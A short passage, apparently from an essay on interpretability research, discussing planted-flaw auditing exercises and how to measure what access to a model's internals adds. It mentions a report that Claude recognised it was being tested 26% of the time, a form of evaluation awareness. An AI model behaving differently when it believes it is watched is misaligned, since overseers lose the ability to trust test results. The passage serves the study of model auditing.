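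The most useful evidence would come from more exercises like the one Amodei described, with a planted flaw. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* reports that Anthropic used one in May 2026 to test a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. To find out what interpretability adds, the organizers would need to give some teams access to the model's internals and others only its behaviour, with the same time and budget. Even then, a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unintended one.
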